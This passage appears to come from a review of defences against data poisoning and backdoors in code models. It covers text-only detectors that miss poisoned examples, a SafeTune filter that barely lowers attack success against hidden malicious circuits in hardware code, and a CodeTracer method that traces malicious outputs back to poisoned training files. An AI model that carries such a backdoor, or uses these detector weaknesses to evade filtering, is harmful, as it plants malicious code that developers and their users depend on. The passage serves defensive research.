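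The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers, which is probably why the detectors missed them. The detectors also used only the text, not a model trained on the poisoned data, so they lacked the amplification that the spectral filter relies on. The result therefore doesn't show how well a filter based on the poisoned model's representations would work.

*SafeTune* (2026) tests a filter on code that describes computer chips, where the attacker wants the model to add a hidden malicious circuit. The filter checks the meaning and structure of each pair of prompt and code before fine-tuning. It lowered the attack success rate only from 94% to 91% on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 96% to 94% on CodeLlama-13B. The preprint concludes that filtering alone isn't enough, and the full defence also rewords prompts when the model is in use.

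A developer who has already caught the model producing malicious code can try to trace that output to the fine-tuning examples responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), another preprint, describes a method for this called CodeTracer. Its standard test has 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files, a rate of 0.025%. The method apparently uses a code encoder to narrow the search to 500 candidates, which GPT-4.1 then examines. The developer does not need to guess the attacker's target, but cannot start the search until someone notices the backdoor's harmful output.
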